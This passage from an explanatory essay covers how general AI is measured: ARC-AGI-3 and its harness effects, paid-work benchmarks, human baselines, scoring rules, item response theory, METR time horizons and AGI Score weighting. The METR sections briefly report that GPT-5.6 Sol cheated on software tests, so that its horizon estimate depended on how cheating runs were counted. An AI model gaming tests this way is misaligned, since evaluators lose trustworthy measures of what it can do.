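The roadmap's examples for the virtual preschool include a well-known test of whether a child understands that other people can have false beliefs. Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is in the room. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam comes back, the system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is.

If this is a single fixed task, a system can learn the answer "the red box" without understanding anything about Sam. A task family would include many versions of the story. In one, Sam watches through a window. In another, somebody phones to tell him the ball has been moved. In a third, the boxes are transparent, so he sees the ball in the blue box as soon as he returns. A system that has only learned the usual answer will get these wrong. Keeping the new versions from developers also protects the test, especially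 when they have a reason to game it.

Adams and colleagues preferred moderately broad families of tasks for a related reason. They expected single tasks to reward systems that do one thing, while families would encourage developers to build more robust and flexible ones. Their ideal challenge consists of a few dozen closely related tasks in an environment that testers draw from a fairly broad class. For example, the system would have to cope with any preschool or textbook, without its developers knowing which one in advance.

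They also considered the risk that someone would write a separate program for each task and add a switch to choose between them, much like Goertzel's grab-bag of specialised programs. They did not think families ruled this out, but many of the competencies concern learning, so even the separate programs would have to learn a great deal.

A family can also be too broad. "Get on well with people" would cover a huge range of behaviour, but two laboratories could hardly agree on how to score it. Even a moderately broad family produces noisier results than a fixed task. For example, one house may have a jar labelled "coffee" beside the kettle, while another has the coffee in an old biscuit tin. Unless all the robots visit the same houses, or each visits many, a robot that happens to get easy houses will look better.

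The wording of a task can also build in assumptions about how a system should work. In another of the roadmap's examples, testers ask a robot about past events that brought it an unusually large or small reward, and it should answer significantly more accurately about these than about random moments. Human memory tends to work this way, but a robot that remembered everything perfectly would fail because it would answer equally well about both. Testing only how accurately the robot remembers the important events would avoid this problem.

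The task on learning from instruction is better designed. The system has to learn to build a structure such as a pyramid faster with demonstrations, rewards and spoken instruction than with demonstrations and rewards alone. Testers compare the system with itself, so poor motor control slows it in both conditions, and the difference between them shows how much it learns from speech.

### ARC-AGI-3 as a video-game scenario

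The ARC Prize Foundation released a benchmark in March 2026 that resembles the roadmap's video-game scenario in many ways. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games that the foundation's own studio designed to be unlike existing ones. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out how the game works, decide what to aim for and carry out a plan.

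Each game starts with an easy introductory level, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, such as green for "go", so that players need only basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and things that pursue goals. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its competition. The hidden games are deliberately harder than the public ones and work differently.

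The score measures how many actions a system needs compared with people. If *h* is the human number of actions for a level and *a* is the system's, the level score is

(*h* / *a*)²

with a cap a little above the human level. A system that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so a system that completes the first four levels with twice the human number of actions gets (10 / 15) × 25 per cent, or about 17 per cent. A low score can therefore come from a system that finishes most levels inefficiently, and a score of 17 per cent does not mean that a system solved 17 per cent of anything.

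The foundation set the human figures by testing 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. Participants attended 90-minute sessions, with no instructions for the individual games, and earned at least $115 plus $5 for each game they solved. The typical attempt took 7.4 minutes. The value of *h* is roughly the median result among the people who completed the level.

When the foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed every level. Six or more people solved many of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of play on the public games that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible, since people who gave up score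 nothing for the levels they did not finish.

Other game benchmarks define the human level differently. According to *VISTA* (2026), researchers using AI GameStore had 106 people play its games and set the human reference of 100 at the players' median score. A score of 100 therefore means matching a typical player, while a full score on ARC-AGI-3 means completing everything about as efficiently as the people who succeeded.

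### One model with two scores

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 per cent on the hidden games for commercial models, and three other leading models scored 0.40 per cent or less. By the end of July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 30.16 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same hidden games, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

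The difference comes from the harness. With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. With the "provider adapter", the model also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses long histories so they still fit. The testers ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which set how much the model may think before it answers.

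| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

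Astra did better with the adapter at the lowest setting than with the standard harness at the highest, and it cost less. The 99.9 per cent run still cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

OpenAI had found the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public games, the model scored 13.3 per cent with the official harness and 38.3 per cent when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again before every move, using a list of recent moves and a few short notes.

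In the roadmap's terms, what a system may remember between moves is one of the assumptions about how it interacts with its environment, so the same games are a different scenario under each harness. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result for different purposes. The standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it.

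The adapter seems to allow a fairer comparison with people. Human testers had no code tools or notepads, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The foundation keeps the standard harness because it believes a future AGI should be able to manage without the extra help. That is reasonable, but a low score under the standard harness may reflect poor note-taking as much as a poor grasp of the games.

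Comparing scores across the two conditions produces badly misleading claims. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although only the second figure came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 per cent is not comparable either, because it comes from the easier public games.

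Keeping a model's reasoning is a general feature that helps with almost any long task, but some harnesses also contain strategies for particular games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the foundation's early trials, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on a version of one game by itself and 97.1 per cent with a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored zero both with and without the harness. Under the roadmap's rule against reprogramming, people who write such strategies have done part of the system's work for it.

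This problem also affects a claim by Strands Agents, which makes a general-purpose harness. Its self-reported score for Claude Opus 5 is 99.95 per cent, against the official 30.16. The foundation released software that gets 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little a high score on them can mean. A near-perfect score is therefore impressive only if the builders of the harness had not seen the games.

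### Which competency the games test

The foundation intended ARC-AGI-3 to test reasoning, not perception. It took the Duke result as evidence that models could read the games well enough, since the right strategy was sufficient to solve one. But people see coloured shapes on a screen, while models receive each picture as text, with thousands of symbols for the individual cells. A model has to work out from rows of numbers where a wall is, which a person can see at a glance.

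*DiG-bench* (2026) replaced the grids in five of the public games with short strings of text, keeping the logic as similar as possible. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, and people lost the efficiency advantage they had on the originals. A preview version of the same model had scored 0.40 per cent on the foundation's hidden games. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the hidden games are harder and some of the original puzzles have spatial features that text can't reproduce. Still, a good part of the early difficulty probably lay in reading the grid.

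*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also argues that perception matters more than planning in these games. It reports a score of 16.53 on the hidden games of the foundation's competition. The competition has a nine-hour limit and its own set of games, so this score is not directly comparable with Astra's.

If these critics are right, a low score on ARC-AGI-3 is ambiguous in the same way as a failure to make coffee. The system may be unable to explore and plan, or it may be unable to see the board. Testers could fill in a small grid for the games too, presenting each one as a picture, as rows of numbers and as a verbal description, and recording which versions the system fails.

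Astra's results show that a system can meet the goal of the roadmap's video-game scenario, learning unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people, at least when the games are simple. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The games also lack several of the eight characteristics. They have no other players whose plans a system must anticipate, and the system does not need to remember what it learned in one game a month later.

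### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Laboratories have no shared benchmark like ARC-AGI-3 for comparing their robots on the coffee test in the same unfamiliar houses, but developers have started to test robots in homes they were not trained in. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that a wheeled robot with two arms, controlled by its π0.5 model, could do chores such as putting dishes in a sink and tidying a bedroom in homes that were not in its training data.

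These trials cover part of the coffee grid. The robot had to recognise unfamiliar furniture and handle objects it had not seen, and its developers could not have programmed every movement in advance. But the trials started inside the home, with people who knew what the robot was for. They did not test whether it could introduce itself to a stranger, notice it had come to the wrong door or make coffee with half the equipment missing. A company that wanted to show progress on the coffee test could add those rows one at a time and have someone outside the company choose the houses.

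### Sampling paid work

A rival approach takes its tasks from the labour market instead of a list of competencies. GDPval is one of the two best-known examples, both from 2025. To build it, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or an engineering drawing. The system receives the request with any necessary files. Other professionals then compare its work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. At launch, they judged the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of cases.

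For the Remote Labor Index, a trial by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 complete projects that human freelancers had already done, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Evaluators compared each AI system's work with the freelancer's to judge whether it was acceptable. The best system produced acceptable work on only 2.5 per cent of the projects.

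The two launches were only about a month apart, and much of the difference in results comes from the scenarios. A GDPval task is a limited assignment with the relevant material attached, and the system has one attempt. A freelance project often requires many files that fit together and software the system has to operate itself. A model that writes a good report in GDPval may therefore be unable to deliver a working game. Neither benchmark includes a client who changes their mind halfway through, as many real clients do.

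Paid work is a natural source of tasks for anyone who accepts Nilsson's employment test, and using it avoids arguments about whether memory and learning are one competency or two. However, a sample of jobs shows much less about why a system fails. If the system delivers an animation in which a character's coat changes colour, it may have forgotten the colour, failed to notice the change or been unable to correct it in the software. The sample also leaves out unpaid activities, including most of what happens in a preschool.

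Burnell and colleagues want anyone who plans to use a system for a particular job to test it on that job, and they think tests of single competencies can help explain why it fails. For the animation, a tester could ask the system what colour the coat was in the first scene, then show it two frames and ask what has changed, then give it one frame and ask it to correct the coat.

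## Scoring each competency against people

Suppose a system watches 100 short animations and correctly names the colour of a character's coat in 90 of them. If most adults get 99 right, the system has a weakness that few people share, but if most get 70, it is better at this than they are. A tester therefore has to test people too, and choose a rule for turning both sets of answers into comparable scores.

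### Google DeepMind's three stages

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues proposed a three-stage protocol. The tester gives the system a broad set of tasks for each of their ten faculties, has a large sample of people do the same tasks, and finds where the system falls in the distribution of human scores.

Each task should be new to the system and isolate one faculty as far as possible. An independent third party should audit the tasks and the results. Burnell and colleagues want the tasks to vary in difficulty and to include some that are easy for people but hard for machines. They also want several formats, because the quirks of a format can raise or lower a score. For example, a multiple-choice memory test may let a system rule out three implausible answers without remembering anything.

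People must work under the same conditions as the system, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. If the system sees each animation only once, people can't be allowed to rewind.

The resulting cognitive profile gives the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues treat a score below the human median in any faculty as a significant weakness. A system above the median in all ten faculties should do well in many real situations. One at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions. They considered requiring the system to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

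Scoring above the median in every faculty is a strict standard. If human scores in the ten faculties follow normal curves and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, which is close to the usual figure for cognitive tests, only about one person in 11 would meet it. The rest would have at least one "significant weakness", so a system that misses the median in a single faculty may be as well-rounded as a typical adult. A tester could show this by also reporting how many people in the sample are above the median in every faculty.

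### Which people to compare with

Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to an American high-school diploma). They want a wide range of people, but they restrict the sample by age and education because they also want to know how a system will do in real situations. Such situations often require knowledge and abilities that people develop fully only in adulthood and usually sharpen through schooling.

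Comparing the same system with a different sample of people can change the result. In the hypothetical example below, a system scores 54 on a reasoning test, and each group's scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| Comparison group | Group's average score | Share of the group the system outperforms |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 50 | 66% |
| Adults with upper secondary education | 53 | 54% |
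| University graduates | 58 | 34% |
| Professional logicians | 65 | 14% |

The system scores above the median of the first two groups and below the median of the others, so someone can claim or deny human-level reasoning by choosing which group to compare it with.

Leaving out adults who didn't finish secondary school raises the standard, although these adults also have general intelligence. A system that scores below the proposed median might still outperform half of all adults. The protocol doesn't specify which country or countries the sample should represent, and the share of adults who finished secondary school differs greatly between countries. Schooling probably affects vocabulary more than the ability to recognise a face, so a different sample could change how a system's scores compare across competencies as well as how high they are overall.

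Percentiles are also unevenly spaced. On a normal curve, moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes a quarter of a standard deviation, while moving from the 90th to the 99th takes more than one. Once a system beats everyone in the sample, further improvement can't raise its percentile.

### Human comparisons published so far

By late November 2026, nobody appeared to have published a full profile produced with the protocol. The closest work is *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), by Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, whose first author also worked on the framework. They adapted the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard clinical intelligence test, for six models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Clinical psychologists scored the answers and converted the scores into percentiles using the test's existing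 human norms.

The models often scored at or above the 99th percentile in verbal comprehension and working memory. On perceptual reasoning tasks, such as completing patterns and spotting what is missing from a picture, five of the six scored below the 1st percentile, and the sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached the 10th.

Using existing norms avoids having to test people, but it breaks the rule that people and models be tested under equal conditions. The people whose scores set the Wechsler norms took the test in person with an examiner, while the models received prompts. The researchers also had to drop the subtests that require drawing or handling blocks, so they could not score processing speed.

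Several models reached the highest possible score in working memory, so the test could not show further improvement. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues therefore built their own benchmark of 428 items, with sequences of up to 1,600 numbers or letters, compared with the Wechsler test's maximum of nine. They scale its results against other models, not people, so it can track changes from one generation of models to the next but can't place them in the human range. Wang had suggested this kind of score, the percentage of comparable systems that a system beats, and accepted that it would be valid only until the set of systems changed.

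Two of the new subtests show why Burnell and colleagues ask for several formats. Both use the same kind of algebra problem about balanced scales, one in words and the other in pictures. Successive Gemini models came close to mastering the word version but improved much more slowly on the picture version. A tester who used only one version would misjudge how well the models reason about quantities.

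Testers can also get a human baseline by reusing data from old experiments. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open-weight models with the human results from 13 types of psychological experiment, after converting the tasks to text. One was the n-back task, in which participants see a series of items and report when the current one matches the item *n* places earlier. A lure is an item that appeared recently, but at the wrong distance. Like people, the models responded more to lures than to comparison items, but they also gave far more false alarms to ordinary items than people did. A tester who looked only at the effect of lures would have called the models human-like.

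Hou and colleagues also sorted the tasks into groups that are supposed to share a cognitive ability. These groups were not reliably better for prediction than random groups of the same size. Under the protocol, the simplest way to score a faculty is to combine the results of all its tasks, but the combined score has no clear meaning if those tasks have no more in common than a random selection. The finding comes from only thirteen kinds of task and one class of models, so it doesn't settle the question, but it is a reason to publish the score for each task as well.

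New tasks need new human data, which can be expensive. Google DeepMind held a competition on Kaggle for tests of five faculties that existing benchmarks cover poorly. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, one of the winners, describes a set of simple games that test executive functions such as planning and switching strategy. In some of them, the player gathers resources or spends several turns building a farm, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku spent five days building a farm that could no longer be finished in time, and continued even after its output described this as a critical mistake.

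Only five people tested the games, and they found the harder set trivial. This is good evidence that some people find the games easy. But a sample of five, in which each person counts for 20 percentage points, is too small to produce the sort of profile Burnell and colleagues have in mind.

### Full completion and partial credit

The scoring rule can affect a result as much as the choice of people. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the system has the same chance of getting each one right, whatever happened on the others. A tester could count only perfect runs, count the steps before the first mistake, or let the system continue after a mistake and count all the correct steps.

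| Success rate per step | Tasks completed in full | Steps completed before the first mistake | Correct steps if the system continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 40% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | 99.9% |

In each row, the system makes a tenth as many mistakes as in the row above. Its developers may have made steady progress, but someone who counts only completed tasks sees a jump from 12 to 82 per cent and then hardly any change. Correcting mistakes also has a large effect. If a system with a success rate of 90 per cent per step repairs half its errors in time, it completes 36 per cent of the tasks instead of 12.

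Goertzel predicted that a general system would improve suddenly once it was nearly complete. A jump in the number of completed tasks isn't enough to confirm this, because the scoring rule produces one even when the success rate on individual steps rises gradually. The tester has to check whether that rate jumped too.

Researchers had a similar argument about language models. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small models lacked and larger ones seemed to gain abruptly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of measure often made the gains look abrupt. As GPT-3 models got larger, their arithmetic seemed to improve suddenly when the researchers marked each whole answer right or wrong, but gradually when they counted how many tokens (chunks of text) separated it from the correct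 answer.

Wei replied that the all-or-nothing measure is often the one people care about, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's training error fell below a certain level, even with graded measures. Scoring rules therefore explain some of the sudden gains, but probably not all of them.

Full-completion and partial-credit scores can't be compared directly. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks carried out on a computer, one model completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks in full, and another earned 72.6 per cent in partial credit. The second score is more than three times as high, but the first model may be better. If every task had 20 equal and independent steps, a model would have to get about 92 per cent of steps right to complete 20.6 per cent of the tasks. A model that got 72.6 per cent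 of steps right would complete only about 0.2 per cent. Real tasks are less regular, so finding out which model is better requires scoring both under the same rule.

Whether to give partial credit or count only finished tasks depends on the purpose of the test. A report that lacks its last table deserves some credit because a colleague can finish it, but a flight booking that lacks only the payment is no use to the traveller. Partial credit can also overstate a system's ability if the easy steps, such as opening the right program and logging in, come first. But it shows developers how far the system got and where it failed. A tester who has recorded every step can publish both scores with little extra work.

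### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Even under a single scoring rule, 70 per cent on easy questions may show less ability than 50 per cent on hard ones. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the items together. Burnell and colleagues suggest it as a more informative alternative to simply combining task scores. In the version with two parameters per item, the probability of a correct answer is

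P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the test taker's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the item, and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply success depends on ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 per cent. When ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 per cent if *a* is 1 and 88 per cent if *a* is 2.

Suppose System A gets 73 per cent on an easy set of questions and System B gets 50 per cent on a hard set. Their scores can't be compared directly, because neither took the other's test. But System C took both, and got 50 per cent on the easy set and 12 per cent on the hard one. If *a* is 1 for all the questions, the hard set is two units more difficult. If the easy set's difficulty is defined as 0, System C has an ability of 0, System A 1 and System B 2. So System B has more ability than System A, despite its lower percentage. With real data,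 a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers.

This would help with human baselines, because nobody can complete thousands of tasks. Each participant could take a different selection, and as long as the selections overlap, the model would still place everyone on one scale. The tester could then count how many people score below the system. But the scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so the scores can't show that System B is twice as able as System A.

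The method also assumes measurement invariance, so it can fail if an item is harder for people than for machines. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues ordered their vocabulary questions from common words to rare ones, which people find harder, but the models did about as well on rare words as on common ones. A tester should estimate item difficulties separately for people and machines, and put both groups on one scale only if the estimates roughly agree.

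Galatzer-Levy and colleagues compared six versions of Gemini using a related model, in which each item has its own difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds of a correct answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were more than 50 times those of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Multiplying the odds by 50 would raise the success rate from 20 to 93 per cent on one question, but only from 90 to 99.8 per cent on another. The researchers call the increase near-exponential, which is true of the odds. But Lewis's objection to other AI scales also applies here, since nothing shows that equal increases in the odds are equal increases in ability.

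### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced a scale based on a more familiar unit, hours of human work, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then tested AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, a person typically takes about 45 minutes to train a simple classifier and about four hours to train a robust image model.

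To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. This is close to the formula of item response theory, but the difficulty of a task comes from timing people and not from the pattern of scores. If a model has a horizon of eight hours and β is 1, it succeeds on 94 per cent of half-hour tasks, 80 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore two hours.

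The hours in a model's time horizon are the time people need for a task. A model with an eight-hour horizon may finish a task that takes people eight hours in 20 minutes. The horizon does not mean that the model can do half of all eight-hour jobs in the economy.

A scale based on how long tasks take people can stay useful for longer than individual tests. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that benchmarks difficult enough for the AIs of later years don't exist yet, so nobody can forecast scores on them. METR's scale put GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same graph as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs.

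When a horizon doubles, the model has the same chance of success on tasks that take people twice as long. The 20-step example suggests one way this could happen. A system that gets 90 per cent of steps right has a 50 per cent chance of completing about seven steps in a row. At 99 per cent accuracy this rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent to 693. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the horizon. This fits METR's 2025 observation that AI agents seemed to struggle more to string together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps.

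Each doubling of task length is not necessarily an equal gain in ability. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may require only fewer mistakes, while going from one-month to two-month tasks may require a system to remember why it abandoned an earlier plan. Task length is a real measure of human time, but how ability relates to human time is still an open question.

### Time horizons in late 2026

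*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of the 50 per cent horizon, which was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it was about 12 hours. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or roughly tripled each year, but its revised estimate of January 2026 suggested growth of about ten times a year.

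But the margin of error has grown too. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours. Testers need both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't to locate its horizon, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones METR had. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and METR considers values above that length unreliable. It reported Claude Mythos Preview's horizon only as at least 16 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated, and METR considered none of these values reliable.

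METR revised the measure in November 2026, using a suite that includes much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months, which is again about tenfold growth a year. These figures are second-hand.

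Longer tasks extend the scale, but it is harder to measure how long they take people. Timing a dozen experts on a 45-minute task takes about nine hours of their work, while timing them on a month-long task takes a year of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the human times for the added tasks are estimates. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two misplaces the task by one doubling on the scale.

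METR has also tried a scale in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. An AI is the cheaper choice only when the budget is below its horizon. METR tested the metric on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where an agent that makes training even 1 per cent faster gets credit for partial progress. The six AI models tested had horizons between $0 and $3,300. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1 per cent gain in speed, but it stresses that this figure is very uncertain. It is based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's assessment of past improvements.

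### What a time horizon leaves out

A time horizon is a single number for one broad kind of work. Like a sample of paid jobs, it shows much less than a cognitive profile about why a system fails. The tasks used to measure it also involve little interaction between people, so a system could have a horizon of several weeks and still be unable to calm an angry customer.

The tasks in the original suite were well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Lee points out that many real tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that the goal may change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the finished work was good.

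METR's newer tests measure some of these competencies. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five varied tasks, including a low-budget version of the training contest and a test of conceptual reasoning. In the November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Separate results like these are a step towards a profile, though they cover abilities relevant to AI research and not the whole human range.

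### Runs, people and hard items

Burnell and colleagues want every estimate of a faculty to include its uncertainty. One source of uncertainty is chance, because a system can give very different results when it repeats the same task. In METR's training contest, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. A tester who had run each model once and kept the best result would have reported that noise as progress.

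Repeated runs also show how reliable a system is, which is separate from its average performance. A system that answers a question correctly 90 per cent of the time has only a 59 per cent chance of getting it right five times in a row. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a reliability benchmark of 544 elementary questions that models should answer correctly every time, even when the wording changes slightly. People can't repeat a test in the same way because they remember it, so a fair comparison uses single attempts on both sides.

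The size of the human sample limits how precisely a tester can estimate the system's percentile. If a system outperforms 50 of 100 people, the 95 per cent interval for its percentile runs from about 40 to 60. With 1,000 people, it runs from about 47 to 53. A sample of 100 is too small to support a claim that a system has reached the 99th percentile, because the result would depend on the best one or two people.

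Hard tasks are usually scarce because they are expensive to write and few people can solve them. If a model solves three of the five longest tasks in a suite, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent. Running the model 50 times on each task would give a more precise success rate for those five, but they would still be the only sample of work of that length.

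An entry in a profile might read: "Memory: 62nd percentile of 400 adults with upper secondary education; interval from sampling people, 57 to 67; ten runs per task; eight tasks that fewer than one adult in ten solved." In this example, the system's memory is probably better than the median adult's, but there is little evidence about very difficult memory tasks. The interval doesn't cover the other sources of uncertainty that Burnell and colleagues list, such as badly worded prompts and tasks that fail to isolate memory, and testing more people wouldn't reduce them.

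## Combining the scores without hiding the gaps

Ten entries like that one fill a page, and funders, ministers and journalists usually want an overall result. A tester who gives a single number has to decide how far a strength in one competency makes up for a weakness in another. Depending on that decision, a system that reads very well but forgets every conversation can be rated excellent, mediocre or useless.

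### Counting the competencies covered

In their 2012 roadmap, Adams and colleagues proposed measuring progress by counting competency areas. If a system performed well on tasks for 25 per cent of the areas, in several scenarios, they wrote that its creators could reasonably claim "interesting AGI progress". At 50 per cent the creators could claim very substantial progress, and at 90 per cent they could say they were "almost there". With 14 areas, these thresholds are about four, seven and thirteen areas.

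This has much of the same problem as counting courses, because the last area may be far harder to add than the others. A system that does well at everything except learning covers 13 of the 14 areas, but people would probably still have to reprogram it for each new kind of task, as with narrow AI.

The count also needs a rule for combining results across scenarios. Suppose a system does well in seven areas when it plays video games and in the other seven when it attends the virtual preschool. Its score is 100 per cent if success in either scenario is enough to count an area, but zero if the system must succeed in both.

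Still, the roadmap's fraction is more informative than a share of judges or courses, because its list is meant to cover human intelligence and a trick that works in one scenario will often fail in the next. Adams and colleagues claimed only that it would give a much better sense of progress than one would otherwise have, not a rigorous percentage. A team can fairly describe what it has demonstrated as "seven areas out of 14, in three scenarios," especially if it names the seven areas it hasn't covered.

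### What the AGI Score adds up

Hendrycks and colleagues published an overall percentage, the AGI Score. It adds up the results in ten domains, each worth up to 10 points, and 100 per cent stands for AGI. The table gives each domain result as a percentage of the marks available in that domain.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
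| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| AGI Score | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points in about two years, and all 30 came from seven domains. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve at all, and those three account for 23 of the 43 missing points. A straight-line forecast of about three more years for the missing points therefore looks much weaker, because it assumes that those three domains will start to improve.

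Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than having a college degree. A score of 57 per cent therefore does not mean 57 per cent of a typical adult's ability.

They also warn that the total "could be misleading", because a system could have an AGI Score of 90 per cent but score zero for memory storage. It would then have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing the cognitive profile as well. Elsewhere they compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, however good the other parts are. That comparison doesn't fit their own formula, because in an average each point gained in one area offsets a point lost in another.

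There appears to be no published AGI Score for any model released in 2026. In August, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57 per cent score is a result from 2025 rather than a measure of the current state of AI.

### Whether equal weights are neutral

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to prioritize breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weighting assumes all the abilities matter equally, which is a strong claim. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, but a system that can't retain anything lacks an essential part of intelligence.

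He proposes calculating the weight of each domain from two quantities:

weight = λ*g* + (1 − λ)*s*

Here *g* reflects how strongly the ability is tied to the general factor in human test scores, and *s* is a judgement of how much other abilities depend on it. Each is a share that sums to 1 across the ten domains. Reynolds would vary λ between 0.6 and 0.9, which gives the human data more weight than the judgement, and publish the resulting range of totals.

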